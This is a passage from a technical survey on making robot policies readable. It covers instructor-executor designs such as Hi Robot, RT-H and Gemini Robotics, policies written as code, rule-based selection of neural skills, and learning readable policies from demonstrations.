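The only difference is that RT-H's executor also receives the task g, so it could ignore the phrase and still do the task. If Hi Robot's executor ignored the command, its actions would follow E(a | o), which is the same whatever the user wants. The robot could not then clear only the trash for one user and only the dishes for another when starting from the same table. Hi Robot does adapt to such requests, so its commands must convey the differences between them.

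This argument applies only to behaviour that depends on the request. If the user wants everything cleared away, the executor could still do much of the clearing from the images alone.

A drawback of Hi Robot's design is that information the instructor leaves out of the command doesn't reach the executor. If a user warns that the cup is full and the instructor sends "pick up the cup", the executor never receives the warning. RT-H also gives its executor the task, because the executor often needs that context. For example, the correct movement for "move arm left" depends on whether the robot is holding an oatmeal packet over a bowl or fitting a lid to a jar.

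There is good evidence that RT-H's executor uses the phrase anyway. On recorded demonstrations from the original kitchen tasks, RT-H's average squared error in predicting actions fell from 24.9 with its own phrases to 17.9 when the team supplied the correct ones. An executor that ignored the phrase would have shown no change. The size of the drop is less informative, because the program derives each correct phrase from the same action that the model must predict.

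The team also tested the robot with counterfactual instructions, which are phrases that didn't fit its task. When its task was to close a jar, it could still follow an instruction to move its arm away from the jar. The team presents examples of this rather than a success rate.

### Correcting the robot during a run

The same ability lets a person correct RT-H while it is working. The operator presses a key to take over, then types a new phrase or uses a shortcut for a common one. The system can display the current phrase to help them choose. The operator's phrase replaces the model's own in the second question. For example, if the robot is about to close its gripper before reaching a can, the operator can enter "move arm forward", and the model works out the exact movement from the image and the task. At regular intervals the operator can keep the phrase, change it or hand control back.

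With these corrections, the robot succeeded almost every time on the eight tasks. Its executor could evidently perform most of the necessary movements, and the difficulty was often in choosing the right phrase.

The team then used the corrections as training data. They collected 30 successful episodes for each task and paired the operator's phrases with the matching images. They trained the model to predict those phrases, giving each correction about 50 times the weight of an ordinary example. For comparison, they trained another version on both the phrases and the robot's movements during the corrections. They also corrected RT-2 by controlling its arm directly through a virtual-reality system, and trained it on the results.

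| Training on corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, phrases only | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H, phrases and movements | 40% | about 49% |
| RT-2, movements under remote control | 25% | 13% |

The team suspects that remote control produced movements too different from those in RT-2's original training. A corrected phrase instead leads to a movement that RT-H can already make. Learning from those movements as well as the phrases was less effective, probably because some of the movements were poor examples. After grasping the jar lid, for instance, the robot almost stopped moving. RT-2's decline is weaker evidence against correction by remote control in general, since the team did only one round with little data.

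Training on phrases made one task worse. The robot would grasp an oatmeal packet and then get stuck predicting "close gripper". The log was clearly useful here, because it showed what the robot was stuck on and helped identify a remedy, adding the correction "move arm up". But the team notes that a policy without phrases might not have got stuck this way.

The same network chooses phrases and carries them out, so training it to choose better ones could also change how it carries them out. To limit this, the team mixed the original demonstrations into the training data, and its measurements on recorded data stayed stable.

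If the operator types "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, there may be no phrase that corrects it quickly, and direct control would be faster. The team found this problem rare on familiar tasks but expects it to be more common on unfamiliar ones. In some entirely new tasks, such as unstacking cups, RT-H picked up the first object unaided and needed only a few corrections to finish.

In Hi Robot, the user corrects the instructor, which then writes the new command. When a user said "that's not trash" while the robot was holding a bowl, the robot put the bowl back. Correcting the instructor is easier for someone who doesn't know which phrases the executor understands. The instructor can misinterpret the remark, but the user can check its interpretation against the new command. Once the robot has done as asked, the user can tell it to return to its earlier task.

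### Orchestrators and action models

Google DeepMind has since built the same division into its main robot models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by the Gemini Robotics Team, calls the instructor an orchestrator and the executor an action model. The orchestrator, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, talks with the user, makes plans and can search the web. It sends instructions in ordinary language to the action model, a VLA called Gemini Robotics 1.5. The orchestrator moves to the next instruction when it detects that the current step has succeeded, whereas Hi Robot's instructor runs on a one-second timer.

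In the team's example, a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model divides this into shorter steps, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes into movements like "close the gripper". A full log would therefore contain the levels of detail found in Hi Robot and RT-H, plus a broader plan. The action model writes the finer descriptions for itself before it acts, so separate evidence is needed to connect them to its movements.

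The team compared this orchestrator with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, on eight long tasks and classified the failures:

| Source of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed at the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

With the better orchestrator, bad timing or failed execution accounts for 13 of the 22 percentage points of failure. So in more than half of the failures, the instructions could look reasonable, and a reader would need timestamps or video to find the problem. As orchestrators improve, mistakes in the text will probably cause a smaller share of failures.

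*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the orchestrator that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. It can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, and developers can connect it to any VLA or to functions such as a robot's navigation system. This flexibility makes the log harder to interpret, because the same words may produce different behaviour with a different VLA. Hansen and Xu tested the orchestrator with a real VLA, a simulated one and a person operating the robot remotely, and it outperformed its predecessor in all three settings. The human operator is a useful comparison because a person will usually take "pick up the cup" in its ordinary sense.

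In a test of how well it follows a task's progress, ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct one of five stages of completion 57.4% of the time. In a separate test of finding when an event happened, its accuracy was 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. These results matter to anyone reading the log, because a new instruction may mean only that the orchestrator estimated the last step was finished.

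Gemini Robotics 2.5, a newer action model, followed in November 2026. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, an orchestrator tracked the workflow while the 2.5 model controlled a humanoid's arms and hands to sort metal brackets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the success rate was 96%, but that the company did not disclose the number of trials.

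Google DeepMind presents transparency as one of the benefits of these models. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (2025) writes that the action model can explain its thinking in natural language, "making its decisions more transparent". On its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the company says that the robot can explain its approach as it acts and that users can redirect it without technical language. The 2025 technical report also claims that people can use the action model's text to predict the robot's next steps, and that this improves trust and safety.

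The report describes its support for this claim as "qualitative evidence". In one example, a humanoid is packing a bag when a water bottle slips from its right hand and lands near its left. The next line of text is about picking up the bottle with the left hand, and the robot does so. This shows that the text can change to match events, but not how often it does or whether an observer would have predicted the movement. The figures for task success, sources of failure and progress tracking don't measure either. To find out, the company could show people the text, pause the video and ask what the robot will do next.

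## Policies written as code or as calls to named functions

If a policy is a program, a reader can look up in advance what the robot will do when a cup slips out of its gripper. Researchers first searched for programs that earn a high reward, and later had a language model write them.

### Searching for a program

In programmatic reinforcement learning, the policy has to be a program in a small language that people have designed for the purpose. The goal is to find the program ρ that maximises

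E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. This is the ordinary goal of reinforcement learning, but the search is harder. Training can improve a neural network by nudging its internal numbers in whichever direction raises the reward. Programs don't allow such small steps, because changing a single `if` to `while` can alter the behaviour completely.

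The 2018 racing-car method of Verma and colleagues avoids this problem by having the program imitate a trained network, but the program also has to fit a template. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues object that templates rule out many useful programs and that somebody has to design one for each task. Their method, LEAPS, needs no template and uses only reward, whereas other methods write programs from recorded demonstrations.

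LEAPS works in Karel, a grid world where an agent walks between walls and handles markers. The agent has five actions and five perceptions, and programs combine these with `if`, `while` and `repeat`. A very simple program might be:

```
while frontIsClear():
    move()
turnLeft()
```

The agent walks until it reaches a wall, then turns left.

In the first of the method's two stages, Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs, unrelated to any task, and used 35,000 of them to train an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a program into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns the numbers back into a program. Training also rewards the decoder for reproducing the original program's behaviour, because programs that look different, such as `repeat(2): move()` and `move() move()`, can do the same thing. If the decoded program produces the same actions as the original for the first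 six of ten steps and then differs, the reward is 0.6. After training, programs that behave alike have similar numbers, which makes it possible to change a program's behaviour in small steps.

The second stage starts when there is a task to solve. LEAPS draws a batch of lists of numbers, decodes each into a program, runs the programs and records their rewards. It then draws the next batch from near the lists whose programs earned the highest rewards, and repeats this until the search converges.

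LEAPS uses neural networks only to find the program. After that, the program alone controls the agent, and people can edit it directly, as Trivedi and colleagues had them do. But the programs are short, with an average of 18 symbols in the training data, and the simulator supplies perceptions like `frontIsClear`, which a robot would have to work out from its cameras.

### Having a language model write the program

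*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to write a program for each new instruction without the search. The prompt lists the robot's available functions and gives a few example instructions, each followed by suitable Python code. If the model's code calls a function that doesn't exist, the system prompts the model to write that function too, and repeats this until every function is defined.

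A system like SayCan can "move the coke can a bit to the right" only if it already has a skill for moving things a bit to the right. The program by Liang and colleagues instead closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position and adds 0.1 to one coordinate. A reader can see that "a bit" means ten centimetres, and can change the number.

The code doesn't always contain the reason for a choice. For "the left most block", the model wrote code that compares the blocks' positions and picks the one furthest left, which will still work if the blocks move. For "sea-colored block", it returned only the name `blue block`. The link between blue and the sea doesn't appear in the program because the model made it while generating the code.

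Liang and colleagues also gave the robot a function for speaking. When a user asked why it had stopped, the model wrote a line that made the robot say it had seen a banana. This explanation doesn't affect the robot's movement and could be wrong, but a reader can check it against the earlier loop, which keeps the robot moving until the detector finds a banana.

### Reading a code policy line by line

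The following invented program, in the style of these systems, clears a cup from a table. Distances are in metres.

```
 1  cups = segment("cup")
 2  if not cups:
 3      cups = segment("mug")
 4  if not cups:
 5      stop("no cup found")
 6  cup = highest_score(cups)
 7  for attempt in range(3):
 8      grasp = plan_grasp(cup)
 9      move_to(grasp)
10      close_gripper()
11      lift(0.10)
12      if height_above_table("cup") > 0.05:
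13          place_on("tray")
14          stop("done")
15      open_gripper()
16  stop("could not lift the cup")
```

- **Lines 1 to 5** look for a cup in the camera image. If there isn't one, the robot looks for a mug, and if that fails too, it stops. Someone who wants the mugs left on the table can spot the problem before the robot moves.
- **Line 6** settles which cup comes first. It is the one with the highest score from the segmentation function, whether or not it is the nearest or about to fall.
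- **Lines 7 to 11** allow three attempts, each of which lifts the gripper by ten centimetres.
- **Line 12** counts the cup as lifted if it is more than five centimetres above the table.
- **Line 15** opens the gripper if the check fails. If the camera underestimates the height, the robot will therefore drop a cup it was holding securely.

The program also has a bug in line 8, which plans every grasp from the cup's position in the original image. If the first attempt knocks the cup over, the next two will aim at where it used to be. A log of instructions would not show this bug, because all three attempts would appear as "pick up the cup".

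A reader can follow the program only as far as its function calls. `segment` passes the word "cup" and the image to a neural network, which returns regions of the image with scores. The program doesn't show why a region counts as a cup. `plan_grasp` typically calls another network, which proposes positions for the gripper. `move_to` calls a motion planner, which is usually an explicit algorithm that engineers can inspect. However, the program doesn't show the path the planner will compute in a particular scene.

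The call `segment("cup")`, much like a message from an instructor to an executor, means what it appears to mean only if the network behind it recognises cups. But a program makes the network's output easier to examine, because it gives the output a name and a place in the sequence. The interface in *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) displays each outline that the segmentation network returns while the robot works. A user can see that the network has outlined the bowl instead of the cup, even if nobody can tell why.

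Fu and colleagues also publish programs written by language models that contain conditions and fallbacks. One program, for wiping up a spill, first prompts a vision-language model to point at the "brown spill". If that fails, it queries a segmentation network for a "stain", and then for "brown liquid". Another program treats a cube as lifted if its average height is above 0.15 metres, and otherwise tries again.

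A third program chooses a grasp by going through the candidates from the highest score down and taking the first in which the gripper approaches steeply enough from above. It requires the vertical component of the approach direction to be below −0.5, which means an approach more than 30 degrees below horizontal. But the comment beside this condition reads "At least 60 degrees downward tilt". The program also prints that it is evaluating the top 10 grasps, although its loop covers 20. Comments and printed messages are easier to read than conditions, but they don't affect the robot's movement, so a reader who relies on them can misunderstand the program even when all of its code is visible.

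### Functions that do more and functions that do less

How much of a robot's work a program reveals depends largely on which functions its author may call. With the high-level functions in CaP-X, one call finds a green cube and returns a suitable grasp. With the low-level ones, the program must outline the cube in the image, combine the outline with depth measurements, convert the result from the camera's coordinates to the room's, choose a grasp and work out the joint angles. The high-level functions consist of these same operations, so the robot does similar work either way, but a program that uses them shows less of it.

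Fu and colleagues compare four settings in which a model writes one program without seeing how it performs:

| Setting | Functions | Information about the scene | Usage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | No |
| S2 | High-level | From cameras | No |
| S3 | Low-level | From cameras | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | From cameras | No |

The experiments covered 12 language models and seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials per setting. Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. The step from S2 to S3 matters most for readability, because the source of information stays the same while the functions become simpler. Success fell at this step even though S3 adds usage examples. Some of the low-level programs did not run.

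For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same functions and reached an average success rate of 88.5%. No model matched this with a single program. But the researchers could run and debug their programs before the final test, so the comparison exaggerates how much better people are at writing robot code.

Low-level functions are less of a disadvantage when models can revise their work. In another setting, a vision-language model describes in words what has changed in the scene after each program, and the coding model uses the description to write the next one. With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with low-level functions as with high-level ones. A fuller system that also reuses helper functions and combines several candidate programs matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. Readers have to follow a series of programs, however,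 because each one replaces the plan in the last.

Seeing more code doesn't necessarily make a policy easier to understand. The published program that checks whether the robot has lifted a cube, and tries again if not, is about a hundred lines long, and much of it converts coordinates. An engineer can find a wrong threshold there, but someone supervising a household robot would probably learn more from ten lines of high-level calls, provided the functions do what their names suggest.

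Researchers have since tested newer models on other benchmarks. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on harder variants of LIBERO.

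### Deciding in advance or after each result

Once the cup program is running, it makes every decision, so it can handle only situations its author anticipated. A model can instead call one function, receive the result and then choose the next. Both approaches leave a list of calls to named functions, but the reasons for the calls are in different places.

URAI, a system by Ge and colleagues, controls the robot through calls to named functions, or tools. A programming agent writes the tools, such as one for pick-and-place, and freezes them before the test. An execution agent, a language model that receives the camera images, then chooses a tool and supplies details such as which pixel to grasp. The tool carries out a complete movement, from approach to retreat, before the model chooses the next tool.

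To test whether choosing the next step after each call helps, Ge and colleagues had two models write a full program in advance using the same tools. The models could first inspect the scene and use the tools to get trial plans. The program then ran without the models. The test covered five tasks, with five episodes per task for each model.

| Model | Program written in advance | Decision after each call |
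|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 60% |
| Both | 24% (12 of 50) | 56% (28 of 50) |

The overall difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. In 17 matched pairs of episodes, only the step-by-step version succeeded, and in one pair only the program did. But five episodes are too few to compare individual tasks reliably, and one task accounts for half the difference. In that task, the robot has to swap two blocks and press a button after each move. The models succeeded nine times out of ten when they decided after each call and once out of ten when they wrote a program. Without that task, the step-by-step version succeeded in 19 of 40 episodes and the program in 11 of 40.

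The programs could also use depth measurements and the tools' replies, but they could not call a vision model on new images. Part of their disadvantage may come from this limit rather than from having to plan ahead. A program that can call an object detector, as in Code as Policies, might do better.

The more successful design gives a reader less information about why the robot acts. In a program, a line such as `if block_on_pad:` before `push_button()` would explain why the robot presses the button. URAI's log contains the call to the button tool and its arguments, but the reason for calling it at that moment lies in the model. The log therefore leaves out the reasons for actions, as a list of instructions like "pick up the cup" does. It is also short. Across the four models that Ge and colleagues tested, an episode had an average of 3.5 to 10 calls that moved the robot, each lasting 29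 to 72 seconds. The tool's code explains what happens during each call.

The arguments passed to a tool can matter as much as the choice of tool. In the simulated shirt-folding task, a person who chose the pixels for the folding tool succeeded four times out of five, while the four models using the same tool succeeded five times out of 40. In most failures by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the first pinch was at the tip of the sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing. The tool's code was readable, but the mistake was in a pair of coordinates that the model had picked.

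### Rules that choose between neural skills

It is possible to keep the reason for each choice in the code while leaving the movements to neural networks. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, do this with a system called NEXUS. At every step, a short list of rules picks one of several neural skills, and the skill picks the action. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen, the rules are:

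1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to collect, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Emunds and colleagues require that the rules' conditions never overlap. If Aᵢ is the set of situations in which rule i applies, then Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ must be empty for any two different rules. Exactly one rule therefore accounts for each choice of skill. Here the word "otherwise" prevents overlap, because it means that a line applies only when the earlier ones don't. The full condition for rescuing a diver is that one is available, no enemy is close, oxygen isn't low and some divers are still missing. Someone who read only the third line would expect the submarine to go for a diver far more often than it does.

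The rules use four yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in only 16 ways, so a person could check every combination. In 12 of the 16, the submarine surfaces whether or not an enemy is close. A designer who considers that reckless can swap the first two rules.

A more flexible version lets conditions overlap. The rules then only determine which skills are allowed, and a neural network chooses the one with the highest estimated reward. In one example, the rules allow both fighting and rescuing, and the network picks fighting. Emunds and colleagues suggest that this is probably because the diver is near an enemy, but a reader can't confirm this from the rules because the network made the choice.

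Emunds and colleagues measure readability by counting rules. The strict version has four rules and needs an average of three checks per decision. An earlier system that used rules to choose individual moves in the same game had 16 rules and needed about 24 checks. The top level is simpler, but the count omits the neural skills, where much of the complexity now is, and the definition of "oxygen is low", which contains a threshold that the reader has to look up.

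Each skill does have a readable reward function, so people can find out what the skill was supposed to learn, though not whether it learned it. A language model drafted the rules and rewards from the game's manual, and people then checked and adjusted them. The resulting agents scored competitively with purely neural ones and did better on goals from the manuals, such as rescuing divers. The agents were tested only in games and were given the positions of objects, and the work included no study of human readers. A household robot would need many more conditions, and Emunds and colleagues note that writing fixed rules for every conflict between skills can make the list of rules long and hard to read.

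### What else people can do with a program

Other software can inspect a program before the robot moves. The system of Liang and colleagues rejects any program that imports other code, uses certain special variable names or calls the Python functions `exec` and `eval`. These checks protect the computer more than people near the robot. Formal checks can also prove, from the text of the cup program, that the robot makes at most three attempts and tries to place the cup only after the height check has succeeded. They can't prove that the cup ends up on the tray, because that depends on what the functions do in the physical world.

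URAI's tools also offer a dry run as a check, returning the planned movement without carrying it out. If a tool rejects a request, it reports which stage failed and why.

How many mistakes could such checks catch? Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, provide some evidence. They tested 216 combinations of tasks, instructions and language models, mostly with 50 trials each, and sorted the failures into four kinds:

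- **Nonsense:** the model adds explanatory text or forbidden import lines, so the program won't run. Software can detect this automatically.
- **Disorder:** the steps are in the wrong order, such as opening the gripper before it reaches the bin. A careful reader can see this in the program.
- **Infeasible:** the program sends the arm to a place it can't reach. The text may look sensible, but a check of the coordinates against the robot's range would find the problem.
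- **Badpose:** the gripper arrives in the right place at the wrong angle and, for example, pushes the bottle it was supposed to open. The cause is in the motion planning, so the program may give no sign of it.

Weaker models failed mostly through nonsense. Disorder was common when the instruction named only an object and an action, such as "throw the rubbish", and much rarer when it also gave the purpose. Once the instructions were detailed, bad poses caused most of the remaining failures. The eight models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are several generations old, so their success rates are out of date, but the pattern is plausible for newer models too. Better models and clearer instructions remove mistakes that a reader could have found in the text, so more of the remaining mistakes are inside the functions.

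Success also rose with more detailed instructions, for example from 69% to 84% for simple grasping and from 14% to 27% for opening a wine bottle. Some of this increase may come from the scoring. The most detailed instructions specified the robot's workspace, and Ying and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the model correctly explained that an object was out of reach.

When a program fails, people can give the model the failed code and a description of what went wrong, and have it write a new version. Ying and colleagues found that this raised success by up to 35%. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system that lets users correct programs in everyday language. A user watches the robot and says, for example, "grasp the cup from the top". The system keeps a trace of the program's run, which helps the language model find the lines responsible.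 The model rewrites them and saves the lesson as a skill for later programs.

ARCHITECT succeeded in 81% of trials on eight tasks with a real robot arm after a person corrected up to five attempts per task. When a vision-language model made the corrections instead, the success rate was 38%. People noticed problems that the model missed, such as the gripper releasing an object too far above a surface. In a study with six participants, the programs for a second, similar task succeeded for four participants with the saved skills and for none without them.

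These results show that a code policy is easy to correct, but they don't show that users understand the code, because users watched the robot and left the code to the language model. The system also has the faults of the functions it calls. Its grasp function is unreliable. If a poor grasp happens to work during training, nobody corrects it, so the saved skills don't cover that mistake when it causes a failure later.

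Yoo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the text of a policy is useful, although the reader in their system, RALLY, is another language model. This model looks for weaknesses in a policy's code and sets up scenes that should make the policy fail. If the code locates objects only at the start, for instance, the model can move an object partway through, which would also expose the bug in the cup program. A second model then revises the code. On 12 tasks, this raised success in unfamiliar scenes by 14.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when the first model could see only records of the policy's runs. The code evidently contains information about future failures that is hard to get from records of past runs.

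RALLY keeps a revision only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on any earlier one, which programmers call regression testing. One could test a neural policy the same way, but a person can also compare two versions of code to see what changed.

Such comparisons are useful even when the model that writes the programs is learning from reward. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model this way and published its programs for stacking a red cube on a green one. Before training, the program moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without having picked up the red cube. After training, it picked up the red cube first and calculated the right height from the sizes of both cubes instead of adding a fixed five centimetres. Success at stacking on a real robot rose from 12% to 76%. Readers can see the effect of training in the program, even though they can't read the changes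 inside the language model. Training did not change the robot's functions, so `close_gripper` did the same thing before and after training.

A function can also change while keeping its name. To make URAI fold clothes, Ge and colleagues had the programming agent revise the pick-and-place tool seven times. The original version would not pick up a shirt because it treated it as a large rigid object. Later versions pinch the fabric, move both arms together and release it just above the layers already folded. A log entry reading "pick-and-place" could refer to any of the eight versions, so a reader also needs to know which one was running. Ge and colleagues record this for every episode.

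## Learning readable policies from demonstrations

Many tasks are easier to show than to describe, so engineers usually train robots on demonstrations. A recording of someone clearing a table contains images and movements, but not the person's reason for picking up the cup first. To get a readable policy from such recordings, someone or something has to supply the words or the program, and usually more than one description or program fits the recordings.

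Suppose that in every recording the person first picks up a blue cup standing near the edge of the table. "Pick up the cup", "pick up the blue object" and "pick up whatever is nearest the edge" all describe these recordings correctly. But on a new table with a red cup in the middle and a blue bowl at the edge, the first instruction refers to the cup and the other two refer to the bowl. In an *ICLR* paper on robots that learn from a few examples, Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that the same actions may be consistent with different objectives. RT-H mostly avoids this problem because its phrases describe only the direction of a movement, not its purpose.

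### Inferring most of the labels

One solution is to have people describe a few demonstrations and let a model label the rest. Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, did this in ALFRED, a simulated household where an agent does chores such as heating an apple. They used written instructions for only 2,000 of their 21,000 training demonstrations, and even those 2,000 didn't show where one subtask ended and the next began.

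Their model treats every demonstration as the work of a latent language policy. The instructor receives the goal g and the instructions so far, and writes the next one. The executor receives this instruction and the camera images, and acts until it outputs STOP. If a demonstration consists of segments with instructions m₁, m₂ and so on, its probability is proportional to

∏ₖ I(mₖ | m₁, …, mₖ₋₁, g) · E(actions in segment k, then STOP | mₖ, images)

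Training looks for the segments, the missing instructions and the network weights that together make the recordings as probable as possible. Searching for all of these at once is too hard, so the procedure repeats three steps:

1. **Segment.** With the instructions fixed, it finds the best places to cut each demonstration. There are far too many possible cuts to try them all. But the executor depends only on the current instruction, so the best cuts for a long stretch always contain the best cuts for a shorter one, and the algorithm can build up from short stretches.
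2. **Label.** With the cuts fixed, another network proposes an instruction for each unlabelled segment. It uses the segment's actions, the next segment's actions and the goal.
3. **Update.** The instructor, the executor and the labelling network all train on the result.

The executor can't help segment the demonstrations until it has had some training, so a simpler statistical model makes the first cuts. This model assigns 87.9% of actions to the correct side of a cut.

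With 10% of the annotations, the policy predicted the recorded actions exactly for 56% of subtasks, compared with 58% with all of them. This fell to 52% when Sharma and colleagues left out the inferred labels and trained the policy only on the 2,000 annotated demonstrations, and to 49% when they kept the inferred labels but did not start from a model pretrained on text. The inferred labels therefore help, though less than the general knowledge of language gained from pretraining.

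Predicting single subtasks is much easier than finishing a chore. On its own, the policy completed no chores, mainly because it could not navigate. It completed 16.1% of chores with a navigation module from another system, and 40.4% with a planner that had exact information about the rooms.

ALFRED also makes labelling easier than on a real robot. Its recorded actions already name objects, as in "put the cup on the table", while a real arm records joint positions. The annotators wrote some directions, such as "turn to the right twice", that are useless in an unfamiliar house. Sharma and colleagues replaced these with instructions like "Find the knife", using the object names in the dataset's plans.

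The formula also shows how the method chooses between labels that fit equally well. Suppose the executor gives the recorded actions the same probability after "pick up the apple" as after "pick up the snack", so that only the instructor's term differs. If the instructor gives the first wording a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.01, the first scores 40 times as high. The labelling network only approximates this calculation, but it also tends to prefer the usual description, so a demonstration made for an unusual reason would probably get the usual label.

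The finished policy writes its whole plan in English, which exposes some mistakes before the agent moves. Given the goal "clean the bowl then slice it", it planned to fetch a knife and slice the bowl. A plan can also mislead the reader with details that look like observations. When the goal was to scrub an apple, the plan mentioned an apple "in the trash can". The instructor receives only text and can't see the room, so it must have picked up the phrase from its training text.

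### Skill codes that get their words afterwards

*LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) learns skills first and leaves people to name them afterwards. Each demonstration comes with one instruction for the whole task, such as "pull the handle and move black mug right", and nothing indicates which movements belong to which half of the instruction.

A skill predictor, which plays the part of the instructor, reads the instruction and the observations and computes a list of numbers. It then replaces this list with the closest entry in a codebook, which has 20 entries in one experiment and 100 in another. The executor receives only this code and recent observations, and acts on them for a fixed number of steps. Both parts train together on the loss

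L = L_BC + λ · L_VQ

where L_BC measures how badly the policy reproduces the demonstrated actions, L_VQ is the distance between the predictor's output and the codebook entry, and λ sets the balance between them.

As in Hi Robot, the executor never receives the user's instruction, so the code has to convey it. But a log of the robot's choices would be only a list of numbers, such as "14, 14, 3". To find out what 14 meant, Garg and colleagues looked at which words appeared in the instructions when the predictor chose it. The words were mostly about closing a drawer. When they forced the policy to use code 14 for whole episodes, the simulated arm usually closed the drawer.

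Forcing a code shows what it makes the robot do, so it is much better evidence than word counts. Those can mislead when an instruction covers two skills, since a code for moving the mug may also turn up alongside "handle". But somebody has to run the forcing test for every code, and again after retraining, because the numbering is arbitrary. Training also doesn't require a code to match anything with a short name, so a code could stand for half of one skill or a mixture of two.

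The codes improved performance in some settings. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, LISA succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar policy without codes. On the hardest level of a grid-world game, LISA did better than the policy without codes when trained on 1,000 demonstrations (49.1% against 44.5%) and slightly worse with 100,000 (69.8% against 72.0%). RT-H's numbered groups of actions had a similar effect.

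### Instructions for the structure and demonstrations for the numbers

A person who gives demonstrations can also explain them. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) describes a system designed for people without technical training. Users teach a car to drive in a simulated racing game by typing instructions such as "slow down before turns" and driving the car themselves with a gamepad. A language model turns the instructions into a short program with named quantities and adjustable weights, and behaviour cloning then sets the weights to match the user's driving.

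One of the generated programs computes the steering like this:

```
raw_steer = w_x * mean_tile_x
          + w_theta * mean_tile_theta
          + w_head * current_heading
```

The first two quantities describe the position and direction of the road ahead, and the third is the car's heading. The language model proposes starting values for the weights, such as 0.3 and −0.4 for the first two. Fitting to the demonstrations then adjusts them.

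The structure limits what the policy can learn from the recordings. If the structure makes braking depend only on upcoming corners, the policy can't learn to brake in response to something else that coincided with the user's braking. This removes some of the ambiguity, but only as far as the user's instructions and the language model's additions are right.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half could give both instructions and demonstrations, while the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could keep adding material and testing the result until they were satisfied.

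On the track they had used for teaching, the two groups reached similar average speeds (51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without). The group with instructions needed 44% less demonstration data. Their policies were also more robust. They were 8.1 points faster on new tracks, 8.5 from awkward starting positions and 11.0 when the researchers added noise to the actions. With 17 people in each group, these differences are statistically significant, but not by much. Both groups rated the system equally usable.

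Zhu and colleagues tested whether the user's instructions mattered, since any compact program might generalise better than a neural network. They had the language model write a program without the instructions and trained it on the same demonstrations. This program did worse in every condition, so the instructions do seem to have mattered.

Users could also display an English summary of the policy's strategy. One summary mentioned a variable called "border", which indicated a sharp corner. The user then typed an instruction containing "border<0.4", and the new program included exactly that condition. Being able to read the policy's strategy helped the user change the policy without having to write code.

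However, the language model writes the summary before training sets the weights, so the summary describes the structure and some constants but not how training on the demonstrations changed them. If training reduced a quantity's weight almost to zero, the summary would still list that quantity as an influence. Users who gave instructions expected more of their policies on the familiar track than the other group did. On unseen tracks, where their policies were also better, the study found no clear difference in expectations. Zhu and colleagues describe the feedback to users as "still very primitive".

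The words can also take on a meaning the user didn't intend. If someone types "go fast" but drives slowly, the system treats the demonstrated speed as fast. The program may then assign a low value to a variable named for a high target speed.

### Coding agents that study demonstrations

Programs that imitate demonstrations predate today's coding agents. *Plunder*, for example, infers small programs from noisy, unlabelled recordings. Coding agents can go further because they can look at the images, write their own analysis code, and test and revise a program before freezing it.

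*Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a few demonstrations to examine as evidence. For each one, the agent gets the robot's path and images from the moments when the gripper opened or closed. *Encore* leaves these moments unlabeled because marking one as a "release" would already be an interpretation.

Demonstrations can supply a goal that the instruction leaves out. One simulated task is to build a tower from blocks and boards, but the instruction doesn't specify which tower. On ten such tasks, programs that agents wrote after studying three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 episodes, while those written without demonstrations never succeeded. One agent without demonstrations noted that "the manipulation is solved; the target structure is not known."

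The recordings also contain details that aren't part of the task. In tic-tac-toe, the agent copied the demonstrators' pauses between turns, and its program kept running out of time. The program succeeded in 5 of 50 episodes, compared with 21 for a program whose author had seen only still images. The recordings don't show whether a pause is part of the game or just how those people played.

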